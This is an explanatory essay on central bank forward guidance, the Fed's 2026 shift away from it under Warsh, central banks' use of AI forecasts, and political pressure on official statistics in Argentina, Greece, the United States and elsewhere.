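A central bank's statement that interest rates will stay low can be a prediction or a promise. Jeffrey Campbell and three other economists at the Chicago Fed named the two kinds in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (2012). Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, forecasts the economy and the bank's likely response. Odyssean guidance commits the bank to a future action, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. The promise matters only if the bank will later be tempted to break it. For example, the bank might promise to keep rates low even after the economy has recovered and inflation has begun to rise.

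In August 2011 the Fed announced that economic conditions would probably warrant very low interest rates at least until the middle of 2013. A business owner could take this as a promise of two years' cheap credit and borrow to expand, or as a forecast of two bad years and cancel the expansion. In December 2012 the Fed dropped the date and said that rates would stay near zero at least while unemployment was above 6.5 per cent and forecast inflation was no higher than 2.5 per cent. That was closer to a promise, because outsiders could check whether the conditions held.

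Researchers try to tell prediction from policy by looking at how markets move just after an announcement, such as an unexpected signal from a central bank that rates will stay lower for longer. They usually look at a window of about half an hour, in which little else is likely to move prices.

| How traders understand the signal | Expected interest rates | Share prices | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
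| The bank has promised looser policy (Odyssean) | Fall | Rise | Rises |
| The bank has forecast a weaker economy (Delphic) | Fall | Fall | Falls |

Campbell and his co-authors also found that when an announcement led markets to expect higher interest rates, private forecasters tended to lower their forecasts of unemployment and raise their forecasts of inflation. Tighter policy should do the opposite, so they concluded that the Fed's statements had been largely Delphic. The economists Marek Jarociński and Peter Karadi later used the share-price test to identify announcements that looked like news about the economy. Collodel (2026) notes in *Interpreting the Interpreter* that the estimated effects of policy itself grew once they removed these announcements.

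The test can miss an announcement that carries both messages, because their effects on share prices may cancel out. A legislator can more simply ask a central banker what the bank will do if its forecast turns out wrong. The bank has made a prediction if it would change its rate, and a promise if it would keep the rate anyway. If it has made a promise, the legislator can ask about the consequences of keeping it.

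### Whether markets learn about the economy from the Fed

If the Fed's announcements change people's view of the economy, the Fed has power over beliefs as well as interest rates. Economists have disagreed for years about whether this happens.

In *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (2000), Christina and David Romer compared the Fed staff's past Greenbook forecasts of inflation with commercial ones. The Fed's were so much more accurate that someone who had both should have given the commercial forecasts almost no weight. Private forecasters also raised their inflation forecasts after the Fed tightened policy, as if the rate rise had revealed what the Fed's staff knew. Edward Gamber and Julie Smith later found that the Fed's advantage had narrowed since the mid-1990s.

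Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson extended the argument to growth in *High-Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (2018). They measured interest rate surprises in a half-hour window around scheduled Fed announcements. A surprise that raised rates by one percentage point was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in professional growth forecasts, even though higher borrowing costs should slow growth. (This figure is scaled up, since actual surprises are a small fraction of a point.) In their model, about two thirds of the effect came from what people inferred about the economy.

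Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson gave a rival account in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"* (2023). Forecasters fill in a survey at the start of each month, often some time before the Fed meets. Suppose they expect growth of 2 per cent, then privately revise this to 2.3 after a strong jobs report a few days later. The Fed has read the same report and raises rates by slightly more than traders expected. In the next survey, the forecasters put growth at 2.3 per cent. A researcher who has only the two surveys and the rate surprise will wrongly conclude that the rate rise, rather than the jobs report, made forecasters more optimistic.

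This explanation requires traders to have repeatedly underestimated how strongly the Fed reacts to news, and Bauer and Swanson argue that they did. Public data available before the announcements could partly predict the surprises, as Collodel also notes. When Bauer and Swanson accounted for the intervening news, the puzzling effect shrank or reversed. They also surveyed the forecasters, and most of the roughly three dozen who replied said they either left their forecasts alone after a Fed announcement or revised them in the textbook direction. Share prices are also consistent with this explanation. Ben Bernanke and Kenneth Kuttner found in 2005 that an unexpected quarter-point cut raises American share prices by about 1 per cent, whereas shares would fall if cuts mainly revealed bad news.

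Bauer and Swanson make the stronger case about the average announcement, but their evidence doesn't rule out that a particular one, such as an emergency cut in a crisis, frightens people. A critic who accuses a central bank of making people pessimistic about the economy should therefore show that the pessimism began after the announcement, not when earlier data came out.

### When markets stopped believing the Riksbank

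A published interest rate path gives a central bank power only if lenders believe it. Lars Svensson, who was a deputy governor of the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, until 2013, calls a path predictable if markets expected it before publication and credible if their expectations match it afterwards (*Forward Guidance*, 2015).

The Riksbank raised its rate from 0.25 per cent in mid-2010 to 2 per cent in July 2011, and its published path then showed the rate going above 3 per cent within three years. Markets expected far lower rates, and publishing the path did not persuade them otherwise. By July 2014 the rate was back at 0.25 per cent, and in February 2015 it went below zero. The Riksbank kept publishing paths that showed the rate rising soon, but the rises repeatedly did not happen.

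Borrowers partly escaped the effects of the Riksbank's mistake because lenders ignored its projected path for interest rates. Long-term rates followed market expectations instead, so credit was cheaper than it would have been if everyone had believed the path. Svensson, who voted against the rate increases, thought inflation was already heading too low and unemployment too high, and a credible path would have made both worse. The Riksbank's inflation forecast was also less accurate because it assumed interest rates that people outside the bank were not planning for.

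The episode shows that a central bank can lose influence over expectations while keeping its legal powers. It doesn't show that publishing a path is always a mistake. If the path had been sensible, disbelief would have weakened a good policy. The Swedish parliament commissioned a review of the period from the economist Marvin Goodfriend and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England who is now involved in the American case.

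### The Bank of England after the Bernanke review

British inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, far above anything the Bank of England had forecast a year earlier. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, to review its forecasting, and his April 2024 report made twelve recommendations. He found that the Bank's recent errors were similar to those of other central banks, but that its software was badly out of date and staff spent their time patching the main model by hand.

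Bernanke's advice on publication addressed the confusion between prediction and policy. He told the Bank to put less weight on the central forecast based on the interest rate path that markets expect, to drop the fan charts and to publish alternative scenarios. A scenario could show, for example, how inflation and interest rates would move if wage growth stayed high. Readers would learn how the Bank responds to events, which is more useful to them than a single forecast based on an assumption the Bank may not share. Bernanke left open whether the Bank should publish its own interest rate path.

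The Bank accepted the review and has changed its publications in stages. Its May 2025 report set out two scenarios, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. Since November 2025, each of the nine members of the rate-setting committee has explained their vote in a paragraph under their own name. The main forecast in that month's report still used the market's path for interest rates.

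Named explanations let outsiders check later whose reasoning held up. Scenarios are harder to check because they come without probabilities, and a bank that publishes several can usually point to one that resembles what happened. Legislators should ask the Bank to give each scenario a rough probability and say in advance which data would make it switch from one to another.

### The Fed drops forward guidance

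Kevin Warsh became chair of the Fed in May 2026 and took the opposite approach to Bernanke's at his first meeting, on 17 June. The Fed kept its rate at 3.5 to 3.75 per cent, shortened its policy statement and removed forward guidance. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026), Warsh told reporters that some of his colleagues thought guidance unsuitable at the moment, while others thought the Fed should not give it at all. Kitco News' *FOMC minutes show a Fed united on rates and communications* (2026) reports that the minutes showed members united on the change.

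Warsh also declined to submit a dot. Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* that the plot had 18 dots instead of 19. Nine officials expected to raise the rate by the end of the year, eight to hold it and one to cut it.

His abstention changed the headline figure:

1. An official who expects no change marks 3.625 per cent, the middle of the current range. An official who expects one quarter-point rise marks 3.875.
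2. With 18 dots, the median is halfway between the ninth and the tenth. The ninth was a "no change" and the tenth was a "one rise", so the median was 3.75, which the Fed published as 3.8.
3. With a 19th dot, the median would have been the tenth. If Warsh had marked a hold or a cut, the Fed would have published 3.6. If he had marked a rise, it would have published 3.9.

In March the median had been 3.4 per cent. Short-term bond yields rose on the new figure, according to investingLive's *Warsh rewrites the Fed playbook as FOMC holds rates* (2026), so investors were still using the dots as guidance on the day the Fed stopped giving it. PBS's *New Fed chair Kevin Warsh holds first news conference* reported that share prices also fell sharply. Warsh tried to play down the projections, telling reporters that his colleagues had submitted them in pencil, with big erasers, and that each official's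 figure was merely more likely than that official's other scenarios.

According to *I Was Wrong About Kevin Warsh* (Brooks, 2026), the Fed voted unanimously in September to raise its rate by a quarter point, and the new median projection showed two rises in 2026. In October the Fed held the rate at 3.75 to 4 per cent, leaving only the December meeting for the second rise.

### The state of the communications review

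Warsh set up five task forces in June, including one on communications. The Federal Reserve's *Communications* (2026) page lists its leaders as King, former Brazilian central bank head Arminio Fraga, and University of Washington professor Peter Fisher. According to the Federal Reserve's *Task Forces* (2026) page, the task forces work independently with support from Fed staff and report to the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the rate. Warsh stressed in June that the committee's 19 policymakers would make the decisions themselves.

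The review covers press conferences, minutes and speeches as well as the dot plot. It is due by the end of 2026, and changes could follow in 2027, according to *Jim Bianco on the Fed's Forward Guidance* (Newman, 2026). In July Warsh said that the dot plot would survive for the short term at least, according to a report from a forum in Portugal (杨, *美联储主席沃什重磅出手*). Thomas Hoenig, a former president of the Kansas City Fed, told the Washington Examiner that he expects the result to be a much more limited framework.

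The Fed has already decided on one change that will reduce what it publishes. On 28 October Warsh announced that one of the eight meetings in 2027 will cover only strategy, with no vote on the rate and no policy statement expected. He expects two such meetings in 2028, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026).

### The case for publishing less

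Warsh's main argument is that market prices are probably the most important source of information for central bankers, and that the Fed loses this information when markets are merely "reflecting back what we've said". This is what the forecaster loses when many people give one public forecast more weight than its accuracy deserves.

The Fed can estimate traders' own views from market prices fairly accurately until traders defer almost completely to its projection. Suppose the Fed projects a rate of 4 per cent, traders' own information points to 3, and the market price is a weighted average of the two. If traders give the projection 50 per cent of the weight, the price is 3.5. The Fed can recover the 3 if it knows the weight, and if it wrongly believes the weight is 40 per cent, it still gets 3.17. If traders give the projection 95 per cent of the weight, the price is 3.95, and a Fed that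 believes the weight is 90 per cent gets 3.5, which is half a point too high.

Markets probably don't defer fully to the Fed's dot plot, which shows officials' interest rate projections. *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?* (2026), a New York Fed staff report, finds that markets adjust to the dots only partially and gradually, because traders treat them as conditional forecasts rather than firm commitments. It also finds that market expectations and the dots converge over time. Traders could be learning from officials, officials could be learning from traders, or both could be reacting to the same news. Bauer and Swanson raised this same difficulty.

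Even without guidance from the Fed, bond prices would still reflect traders' guesses about what it will do, because it sets short-term rates. Before the September meeting, after three months without guidance, expected rates had risen notably, and the manager of the Fed's market operations attributed the rise partly to the Fed's own communications, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026).

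A stronger argument is Warsh's long-standing complaint that officials who publish a path feel bound to follow it. *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting* (Mahedy, 2026) is scathing about how Warsh has managed the change, but agrees that officials were becoming cornered by their own published forecasts. In September 2020 the Fed pledged to keep its rate near zero until the economy reached full employment and inflation was at 2 per cent and on course to exceed it for a time. Inflation passed 5 per cent in the summer of 2021, but the Fed did not raise its rate until March 2022. Nobody can say how much of the delay came from the pledge, because officials also believed that the inflation would be temporary.

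Critics also say the Fed forecasts badly. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, thinks the dot plot, which shows policymakers' interest rate projections, is more trouble than it is worth. In March 2021 the median projection showed no rise before 2024, but by July 2023 the rate was above 5 per cent. But the Fed cannot set a rate without a private view of where inflation is going. If it stops publishing that view, it will still make errors, and outsiders will no longer be able to find them.

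### Who gains when a central bank says less

When a central bank stops explaining its intentions, people still need to predict its decisions, so they turn to whoever seems to know. Banks, consultancies and newsletter writers sell interpretations of the Fed's intentions, which become more valuable as the Fed publishes less. Their advice can be wrong in costly ways. Brooks, a private forecaster, expected a reassuring message alongside the September rate rise and admitted the next day that he had misread the Fed completely. A large fund can buy several such opinions and compare them, but a household with a variable-rate loan probably can't.

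People with personal access to officials gain more. In October 2012 the consultancy Medley Global Advisors sent clients details of the Fed's confidential September discussions a day before the minutes came out. Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, resigned in 2017 after admitting that he had spoken to Medley's analyst. *Stock Returns over the FOMC Cycle* (2019), by Anna Cieslak, Adair Morse and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen, found that since 1994 American shares had earned their whole premium over safe assets in alternate weeks, counting from each Fed meeting. The three economists think informal contacts between Fed officials, journalists and financiers carried news to the market, though their evidence for this is circumstantial. Both cases come from years in which the Fed was becoming more open, so leaks don't depend on greater secrecy, but greater secrecy would make each leak more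 valuable.

Fed chairs have long met privately with the Treasury secretary every week, and Warsh has continued the practice. These meetings add little when the Fed publishes a full account of its thinking, but if it publishes little, the Treasury may know much more than Congress does.

The Fed could also improve its forecasts instead of withdrawing them. The dot plot doesn't show why an official wants a given rate. Two officials may mark the same high rate, one because they fear inflation and the other because they expect strong growth. Money and Banking's *The Fed's Five Task Forces* agrees with Warsh that more communication isn't the same as better communication, but faults the Fed for saying too little about how it would react to events. It proposes printing each official's rate path beside the same official's forecasts of inflation, unemployment and growth. It also proposes naming the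 officials, so that outsiders could see whose view of the economy has proved accurate, and expects the Fed to resist this most strongly.

This proposal answers the lock-in argument better than silence does. An official who has published "4 per cent if inflation stays at 3" can change the rate when inflation changes without breaking a promise. The proposal also gives the public a record to audit. However, naming officials would show a president who wants lower rates whom to press. In the survey behind Brookings' *Grading Fed communications* (2026), three quarters of the Fed watchers who replied rated the threat to the Fed's independence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They gave its communications a median grade of B+, and about a third wanted officials to speak in public less often. Only 52 of the 291 people asked replied, according to Brookings' *2026 Fed comms survey* (2026), and 20 of those work for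 private firms that have an interest in the answer. The Fed could publish the linked forecasts at once under fixed pseudonyms and release the names after five years, the same delay it uses for staff forecasts.

### Central banks and AI forecasts

Central banks have so far used language models more to read text than to predict the economy. Collodel, an economist at the Central Bank of Malta, lists several examples. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has trained models to detect whether a statement leans towards higher or lower interest rates, and Germany's Bundesbank has a system called MILA that analyses the European Central Bank's statements sentence by sentence.

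Collodel also tries to predict how markets will react. For each of 293 European Central Bank press conferences between 1998 and 2026, a Gemini model plays 30 invented traders with different attitudes to risk, biases and styles of analysis. Each trader reads the transcript and forecasts three-month, two-year and ten-year interest rates. Collodel uses the spread of the 30 forecasts to measure how much the traders disagree, compares it with how widely market rates moved the following day, and finds a correlation of 0.53 for two-year rates. The result held for conferences after January 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. This leaves most of the movement unexplained, but it is good enough to warn a drafter that a sentence may confuse people.

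Collodel wants central banks to test their wording on simulated traders before release. A bank could use this method to remove ambiguity, but it could also try twenty versions of a gloomy forecast and publish whichever moved the simulated traders least, or most. Every sentence in the chosen version might be true, and outsiders wouldn't know about the other nineteen. Banks that test their wording should keep all the drafts and simulated reactions, and release them later with their staff forecasts.

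Research on machine learning forecasts is further along than their official use. Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici of the St. Louis Fed had a Google language model forecast American inflation for 2019 to 2023, and its errors were smaller than those of professional forecasters in most years. The model's training data included part of that period, so it may have reproduced some known figures instead of forecasting them. Economists at the European Central Bank tested an older kind of machine learning, which averages many decision trees, on euro area inflation. It was competitive with other methods, and its central forecasts closely tracked the ones the bank had produced with human judgement. A bank that uses such a model to check its staff's forecasts should therefore expect the two to agree often, including when both are wrong.

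The public also has AI forecasts, and these could move inflation as well as predict it. Beretta, Dianova and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based forecasting and market expectations*, describe how this might happen and discuss eight strategies for central banks. If millions of people ask a few similar systems where prices are heading, they get similar answers. Workers who expect 4 per cent inflation ask for larger pay rises and firms that expect it raise prices sooner, which helps make the forecast come true. The argument is a conceptual model without data.

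There is some evidence that forecasts influence what people believe. In a randomised trial reported in *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (2022), Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber gave nearly 20,000 Americans different information about inflation. Being told the Fed's inflation target changed people's expectations about as much as reading the Fed's whole policy statement, while reading a newspaper article about the Fed's meeting had about half the effect. A chatbot that answers a question with a single number is more like the short message about the target than the newspaper article.

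The effect on inflation is probably small today. Suppose the common AI forecast is one point too high. If 30 per cent of the people who set wages and prices consult it and raise their expectations by half a point, average expectations rise by 0.15 points. If half of that reaches prices, inflation rises by less than 0.1 points. If 90 per cent consult it and raise their expectations by 0.8 points, inflation rises by about 0.36 points, which is enough to matter to a bank with a 2 per cent target. The bank can offset this by raising its rate, but only if it notices that the expectations come from a faulty forecast and not from real pressure on prices.

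Warsh's plan is for the Fed to say less so that market prices reflect independent judgements about the economy. But if traders rely on the same few AI forecasters instead, prices will reflect those forecasts rather than the Fed's. A central bank that uses the same models may then mistake the agreement for confirmation of its own forecasts.

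## Checking official statistics and government forecasts for political pressure

Central bank staff, finance ministries and AI forecasters mostly start from the same official figures for prices, jobs and output. If someone has distorted those figures or failed to collect them properly, every forecast based on them will tend to be wrong in the same direction, so comparing the forecasts will not reveal the problem.

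How much an error in official statistics distorts a forecast depends on which figure it affects. If a statistics office overstates the size of the economy by 2 per cent, a five-year forecast with the right growth rate will also be about 2 per cent too high. If the office overstates growth by one percentage point a year and the forecaster takes that as the trend, the five-year forecast will be about 5 per cent too high. In the United States, the first official figures for May and June 2025 showed employers adding about 145,000 jobs a month. On 1 August the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut the average to about 16,000. Extending the trend for a year would have given a forecast of about 1.7 million new jobs before the revision and about 200,000 after it. The head of the bureau lost her job over the revision the same day, though nobody has produced evidence that it was dishonest.

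### How states came to hold authority over numbers

Early states counted people to tax and conscript them, and often kept the results to themselves. Sweden began regular national population tables in 1749 and at first treated the totals as a state secret. The US Constitution required a census every ten years, beginning in 1790, to divide House seats among the states, so the count directly affected political power. During the nineteenth century, most European governments set up statistical offices that published regular tables.

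Alain Desrosières, a French statistician and historian, argued in *The Politics of Large Numbers* (1993) that statistical offices helped to create the things they counted. Before anyone can count the unemployed, somebody has to decide whether a docker who finds work two days a week is unemployed. Once laws, newspapers and wage negotiations use the category, that decision affects people's lives, though few of them remember that anyone made it.

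National accounts applied the same approach to the whole economy. The economist Simon Kuznets gave the US Senate estimates of national income in 1934. The British Treasury published its own in 1941, when it needed to know how much war spending the economy could bear without inflation. These accounts gave forecasters a set of totals that had to add up. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 gave some of these totals legal force by limiting government deficits in the European Union to 3 per cent of GDP. Since then, a statistician's decision on whether a loss-making railway counts as part of the government may determine whether a country is within the limit.

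Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) argues that officials adopt strict numerical rules when outsiders distrust them. French state engineers in the nineteenth century had enough standing to rely on their own judgement, while the US Army Corps of Engineers, which faced rival agencies and a suspicious Congress, developed rigid calculations of costs and benefits. Porter calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Officials who have won trust by giving up discretion can quietly regain some discretion by influencing the numbers.

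### Five places where pressure enters

| Where | What someone can do | Case | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Dismiss or prosecute the person who signs off the figure | Greece, United States | The terms of appointment, and who left and why |
| Definitions | Change what counts | British unemployment in the 1980s | The old series recalculated under the new definition |
| Data | Cut the sample, or find out who is in it | Canada's census, Argentina | Response rates, sample sizes and gaps |
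| Assumptions | Choose a convenient growth rate | Budget forecasts in 33 countries | The forecast under an outside panel's assumptions |
| Timing | Delay bad news, or see it first | Greece before the 2009 election | The release calendar and the early access list |

Political pressure on definitions is hard to prove from a single change, because most changes have a respectable reason. Between 1979 and the mid-1990s, British governments changed the rules for counting unemployed benefit claimants about thirty times, and nearly every change lowered the total. If neutral changes were equally likely to raise or lower a total, ten in a row would all lower it about once in a thousand times. The direction of the changes is therefore better evidence of pressure than the merits of any one of them. In 1998 a new government made a household survey the main measure of unemployment, and the survey's results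 do not depend on benefit rules.

A government can also damage official statistics by changing how data are collected, without altering any figures. In 2010 Canada replaced its compulsory long census form with a voluntary survey. The chief statistician, Munir Sheikh, resigned because ministers had implied that the statistics office supported the change. The response rate fell from about 94 per cent to 69 per cent, and the office withheld results for more than a thousand small communities because they were too unreliable. Canada restored the compulsory form for the 2016 census, but it cannot recover the missing data for 2011.

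The timing of official figures matters most before an election. In the spring of 2009, the Greek government told the European Commission to expect a deficit of 3.7 per cent of GDP that year. Greece voted in October, and within weeks the new government put the figure at 12.5 per cent.

### Argentina's inflation figures

Argentine inflation passed 12 per cent in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to bring it down. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) notes that the government tried to identify the shops that the official price collectors visited. Statistics offices keep such lists secret because an official who has one could press those few shops to hold their prices down, and the index would then accurately record unrepresentative prices. That would be steering a statistic instead of a forecast. In January 2007 the government went further, taking direct control of the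 statistics institute, INDEC, and firing the people responsible for the price index.

Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, checked Argentina's official inflation figures against prices collected independently. Every day from October 2007 to March 2011, software copied the prices on the website of the country's largest supermarket. Cavallo combined them using official weights and compared the resulting index with the official one for the same kinds of goods. Online prices rose by an average of 20.14 per cent a year, while the official index rose by 8.38 per cent. Taking one third of the online inflation rate gave the closest match to the official index.

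One supermarket is a small sample, so Cavallo ran the same comparison in four other countries. Average inflation in Chile was 3.00 per cent in online prices and 3.19 per cent in the official figures, and in Venezuela it was 27.43 per cent and 29.38 per cent. The two measures also matched closely in Brazil and Colombia. In Argentina the gap remained when Cavallo used a second supermarket, only goods under price controls, or a basket of 45 basic foods that copied the official one. During a farmers' strike in March 2008, the online cost of that basket jumped, while its official cost hardly moved.

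Over longer periods the official index rose and fell in step with online prices. Altering the index by changing thousands of individual prices would probably have disturbed this pattern, and would have needed many people. Cavallo thinks it more likely that someone reduced the total at the end of the process, where only a handful of people would see it.

The Treasury was the most obvious beneficiary, because Argentina had issued bonds whose value rose with the official index. That index grew by 35 per cent while online prices doubled. A bond worth 100 pesos at the start would have risen to 135, but it needed to reach about 200 to keep its buying power. The holder would have lost about a third of the bond's real value to the government. The true loss may have been smaller or larger, because the online index covers only supermarket goods.

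The federal government may also have gained at the provinces' expense. A budget that forecasts too little inflation also forecasts too little tax revenue in pesos, and some economists argue that this let the government avoid sharing the excess. Cavallo considers both gains negligible compared with the damage. He thinks the government probably meant to hide a temporary rise in inflation and then found it increasingly hard to admit the lie.

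Argentina's low inflation figures distorted other official statistics. The official poverty rate was 9.9 per cent in 2011, but 25.9 per cent when calculated with online food prices. Using online prices also reduced estimated growth in the year to March 2011 from the official rate of about 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Overstating growth cost the government money, because it had issued securities that paid out when official growth was high enough. In 2023 a London judge ordered Argentina to pay holders of those securities about €1.3 billion over its calculation of growth for 2013.

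A careful reader could have found signs of manipulation in the government's own numbers. Until 2006, consumer prices moved closely with the GDP deflator, the price measure statisticians use to calculate real growth. From 2007, the official deflator rose much faster than the consumer price index. Cavallo argues that a deflator as low as the official consumer index would have produced implausibly high growth rates, and that few journalists looked at the deflator. The government also raised the minimum wage by about 25 per cent in both 2011 and 2012, so it was not acting on its own inflation figure.

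Independent economists published their own estimates until February 2011, when several received letters that imposed large fines and threatened them with jail. Most stopped publishing, and seven provinces announced that they would no longer publish their own estimates. The government could not stop Cavallo's software, which ran abroad, from collecting prices.

Argentina later rebuilt its index, but the dispute over who controls it has returned. In February 2026 the head of INDEC, Marco Lavagna, resigned after the government postponed an updated basket of goods days before it was due to be used. Ministers said they wanted inflation to fall further before the change. The old basket may have been compiled honestly, but a government that decides when to update it based on the inflation rate is influencing the statistic.

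### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Greek governments had understated their deficits. In 2010, under pressure from its creditors, Greece set up an independent statistics office, ELSTAT. Andreas Georgiou, a Greek statistics expert at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), became its president that August. In November he sent Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, a revised 2009 deficit of 15.4 per cent of GDP. Part of the increase arose because ELSTAT began counting several loss-making public companies as part of the government, as European rules required.

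Prosecutors accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to push Greece deeper into austerity. Judges cleared him of this charge for the third time in 2019 (Xafa, 2025, *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*). But in 2017 an appeals court had given him a suspended two-year sentence for breach of duty, because he had sent the figures to Eurostat without asking ELSTAT's board to approve them. The European statistics code gives the head of a statistics office "sole responsibility" for such decisions, so that deficit figures are not put to a vote.

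Georgiou also lost a civil case for "simple slander", which in Greek law covers true statements that damage someone's reputation. The Supreme Court annulled that decision in May 2023, according to Amstat News (2023). Two months earlier, the European Court of Human Rights had ruled that Greece denied him a fair trial for breach of duty. The Supreme Court annulled his breach of duty conviction in September 2026, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported.

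Xafa, a former member of the IMF's executive board, thinks the case suited both parties that governed during those years, because if a statistician had invented the deficit, neither party's policies had bankrupted the country. The accusation does not fit the dates. Greece agreed its first bailout in May 2010, three months before Georgiou took office, when the official deficit was already 13.6 per cent. Yet bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026), a sympathetic account of the annulment, still calls his figures the spark that started the crisis.

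The accusers were right that the revision mattered. Greece had promised to bring its deficit below 3 per cent, and starting from 15.4 per cent instead of 13.6 meant finding about €4 billion more a year. But nobody has shown that the revised figure was wrong. The European Commission said it had full confidence in ELSTAT's data, and Greek governments of both parties kept using the same methods while the courts pursued the man who had introduced them.

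### The dismissal of the American labour statistics chief

Erika McEntarfer became commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in January 2024. On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000, according to PBS. Donald Trump dismissed her the same day.

Trump gave several reasons. He said the numbers were "rigged" to make Republicans and himself look bad, and that the bureau had faked figures before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He also argued that nobody could make such large errors honestly. Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, said the president wanted his own people at the bureau to make the figures more transparent and reliable.

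Trump offered no evidence of rigging when he fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. *Trump's baseless 'manipulated' data claim in firing BLS chief Erika McEntarfer* (Jacobson, 2025) places his accusation in a long history of similar ones. Economists who had served presidents of both parties defended McEntarfer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data* (2025). William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. The commissioner does not collect or calculate the figures and sees them only after staff have finished.

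The bureau's record before the election also counts against the claim, because it published two figures that someone rigging the numbers for Harris would not have published. In August 2024 the bureau announced that it had probably overcounted jobs by 818,000 in the year to March. On 1 November, four days before the vote, it reported growth of only 12,000 jobs in October.

The size of the revisions has an ordinary explanation. The bureau publishes its first estimate before many employers have replied, then revises it twice as more answers arrive. The share of firms that take part has fallen sharply since the pandemic, which makes early estimates less reliable. This decline is a good reason to spend more on the survey or to publish the likely size of a revision more prominently, but dismissing the commissioner does not improve the survey or the way its likely revisions are reported.

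Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, who had worked at the bureau since 2015, by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Hours earlier, the bureau had revised down its job figures for May and June by the most since the revisions that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal. It had also reported job losses in some months of 2025 and 2026 and a jump in inflation. If the dismissal was meant to produce flattering figures, it has not worked so far.

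The bureau has suffered more from lost staff and money. Mutikani reported that more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. In 2025 the bureau shrank the sample for its consumer price index and stopped calculating about 350 producer price indexes. Because of a 43-day government shutdown, it published no unemployment rate for October, the first gap in the survey's history, and no monthly inflation rates for October or November. It in effect assumed that rents did not rise in October, which lowered measured inflation for months afterwards. A forecaster who used those figures would have started from an inflation rate that was too low, although nobody had manipulated the data.

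Matsumoto has promised that career staff will approve any change to data or methods, and that the bureau will announce each change in advance, along with the research behind it. Outsiders can check that promise each time a method changes. But career staff could still lose their independence. The administration plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, fears that the plan will include statisticians, whose numbers affect policy although they do not make it.

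### Optimism in budget forecasts

Political pressure on a forecast is harder to detect than pressure on a statistic, because the outcome is not yet known. A finance minister can bias a forecast without falsifying anything by choosing the higher of two reasonable growth rates.

In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), the economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, especially those that looked further ahead.

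| Years ahead | Growth forecast too high by (percentage points) | Budget balance forecast too high by (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Some of this is bad luck, since the data include the crash of 2008 and 2009, which very few people foresaw. But Frankel also found that governments were more optimistic during booms, when they forecast that the boom would last and saw no need to save. Eurozone governments, which had to satisfy the European deficit rules, were more biased than others. When a rule applies to a forecast, a minister can comply by raising the growth forecast, which is easier than raising taxes.

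Frankel's exception is Chile, which since 2001 has based its budgets on an estimate of what revenue would be in a normal year. That estimate depends mostly on assumptions about the long-run price of copper, Chile's main export, and the economy's trend growth. Each year the government asks a panel of outside experts to estimate both, discards the highest and lowest estimates, and averages the rest, so it does not choose either figure itself.

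Chile's 2007 budget used the panel's long-run copper price of 121 US cents a pound, while the market price that year averaged more than 320. The finance ministry had to treat most of the extra income as temporary, and Chile ran a surplus of nearly 8 per cent of GDP, which gave it money to spend in the 2009 recession. A minister could have argued in 2007 that copper would stay expensive, and would have been largely right, as prices recovered quickly after the crash. The panel's advantage over a minister was that its members did not gain from forecasting high prices.

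The outside panels that set some of the assumptions do not protect the rest of the forecast. In 2024 Chile missed its budget target by a wide margin, largely because tax revenue fell well short of the finance ministry's own estimate. Auditors should look hardest at the assumptions the government still sets itself.

### Politics in the IMF's forecasts

Investors and poorer governments often treat the IMF's forecasts as a neutral alternative to a finance ministry's. Axel Dreher, Silvia Marchesi and James Vreeland tested that neutrality in *The Political Economy of IMF Forecasts* (2008), using forecasts for 157 countries between 1999 and 2005. Countries that voted with the United States at the United Nations received lower inflation forecasts as their elections approached. Countries that owed the IMF a lot also received lower inflation forecasts. The economists call this defensive forecasting,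 because a bad forecast for a large borrower would reflect badly on the loan.

These are correlations. IMF staff rely partly on figures from the governments they assess, so a government that skews its own forecast before an election may pass the bias on without anyone at the IMF intending it. To tell inherited bias from deliberate bias, an investigator would need to see the staff's early drafts as well as the published forecast. The distinction matters less to people who use the forecast, since it is too low either way.

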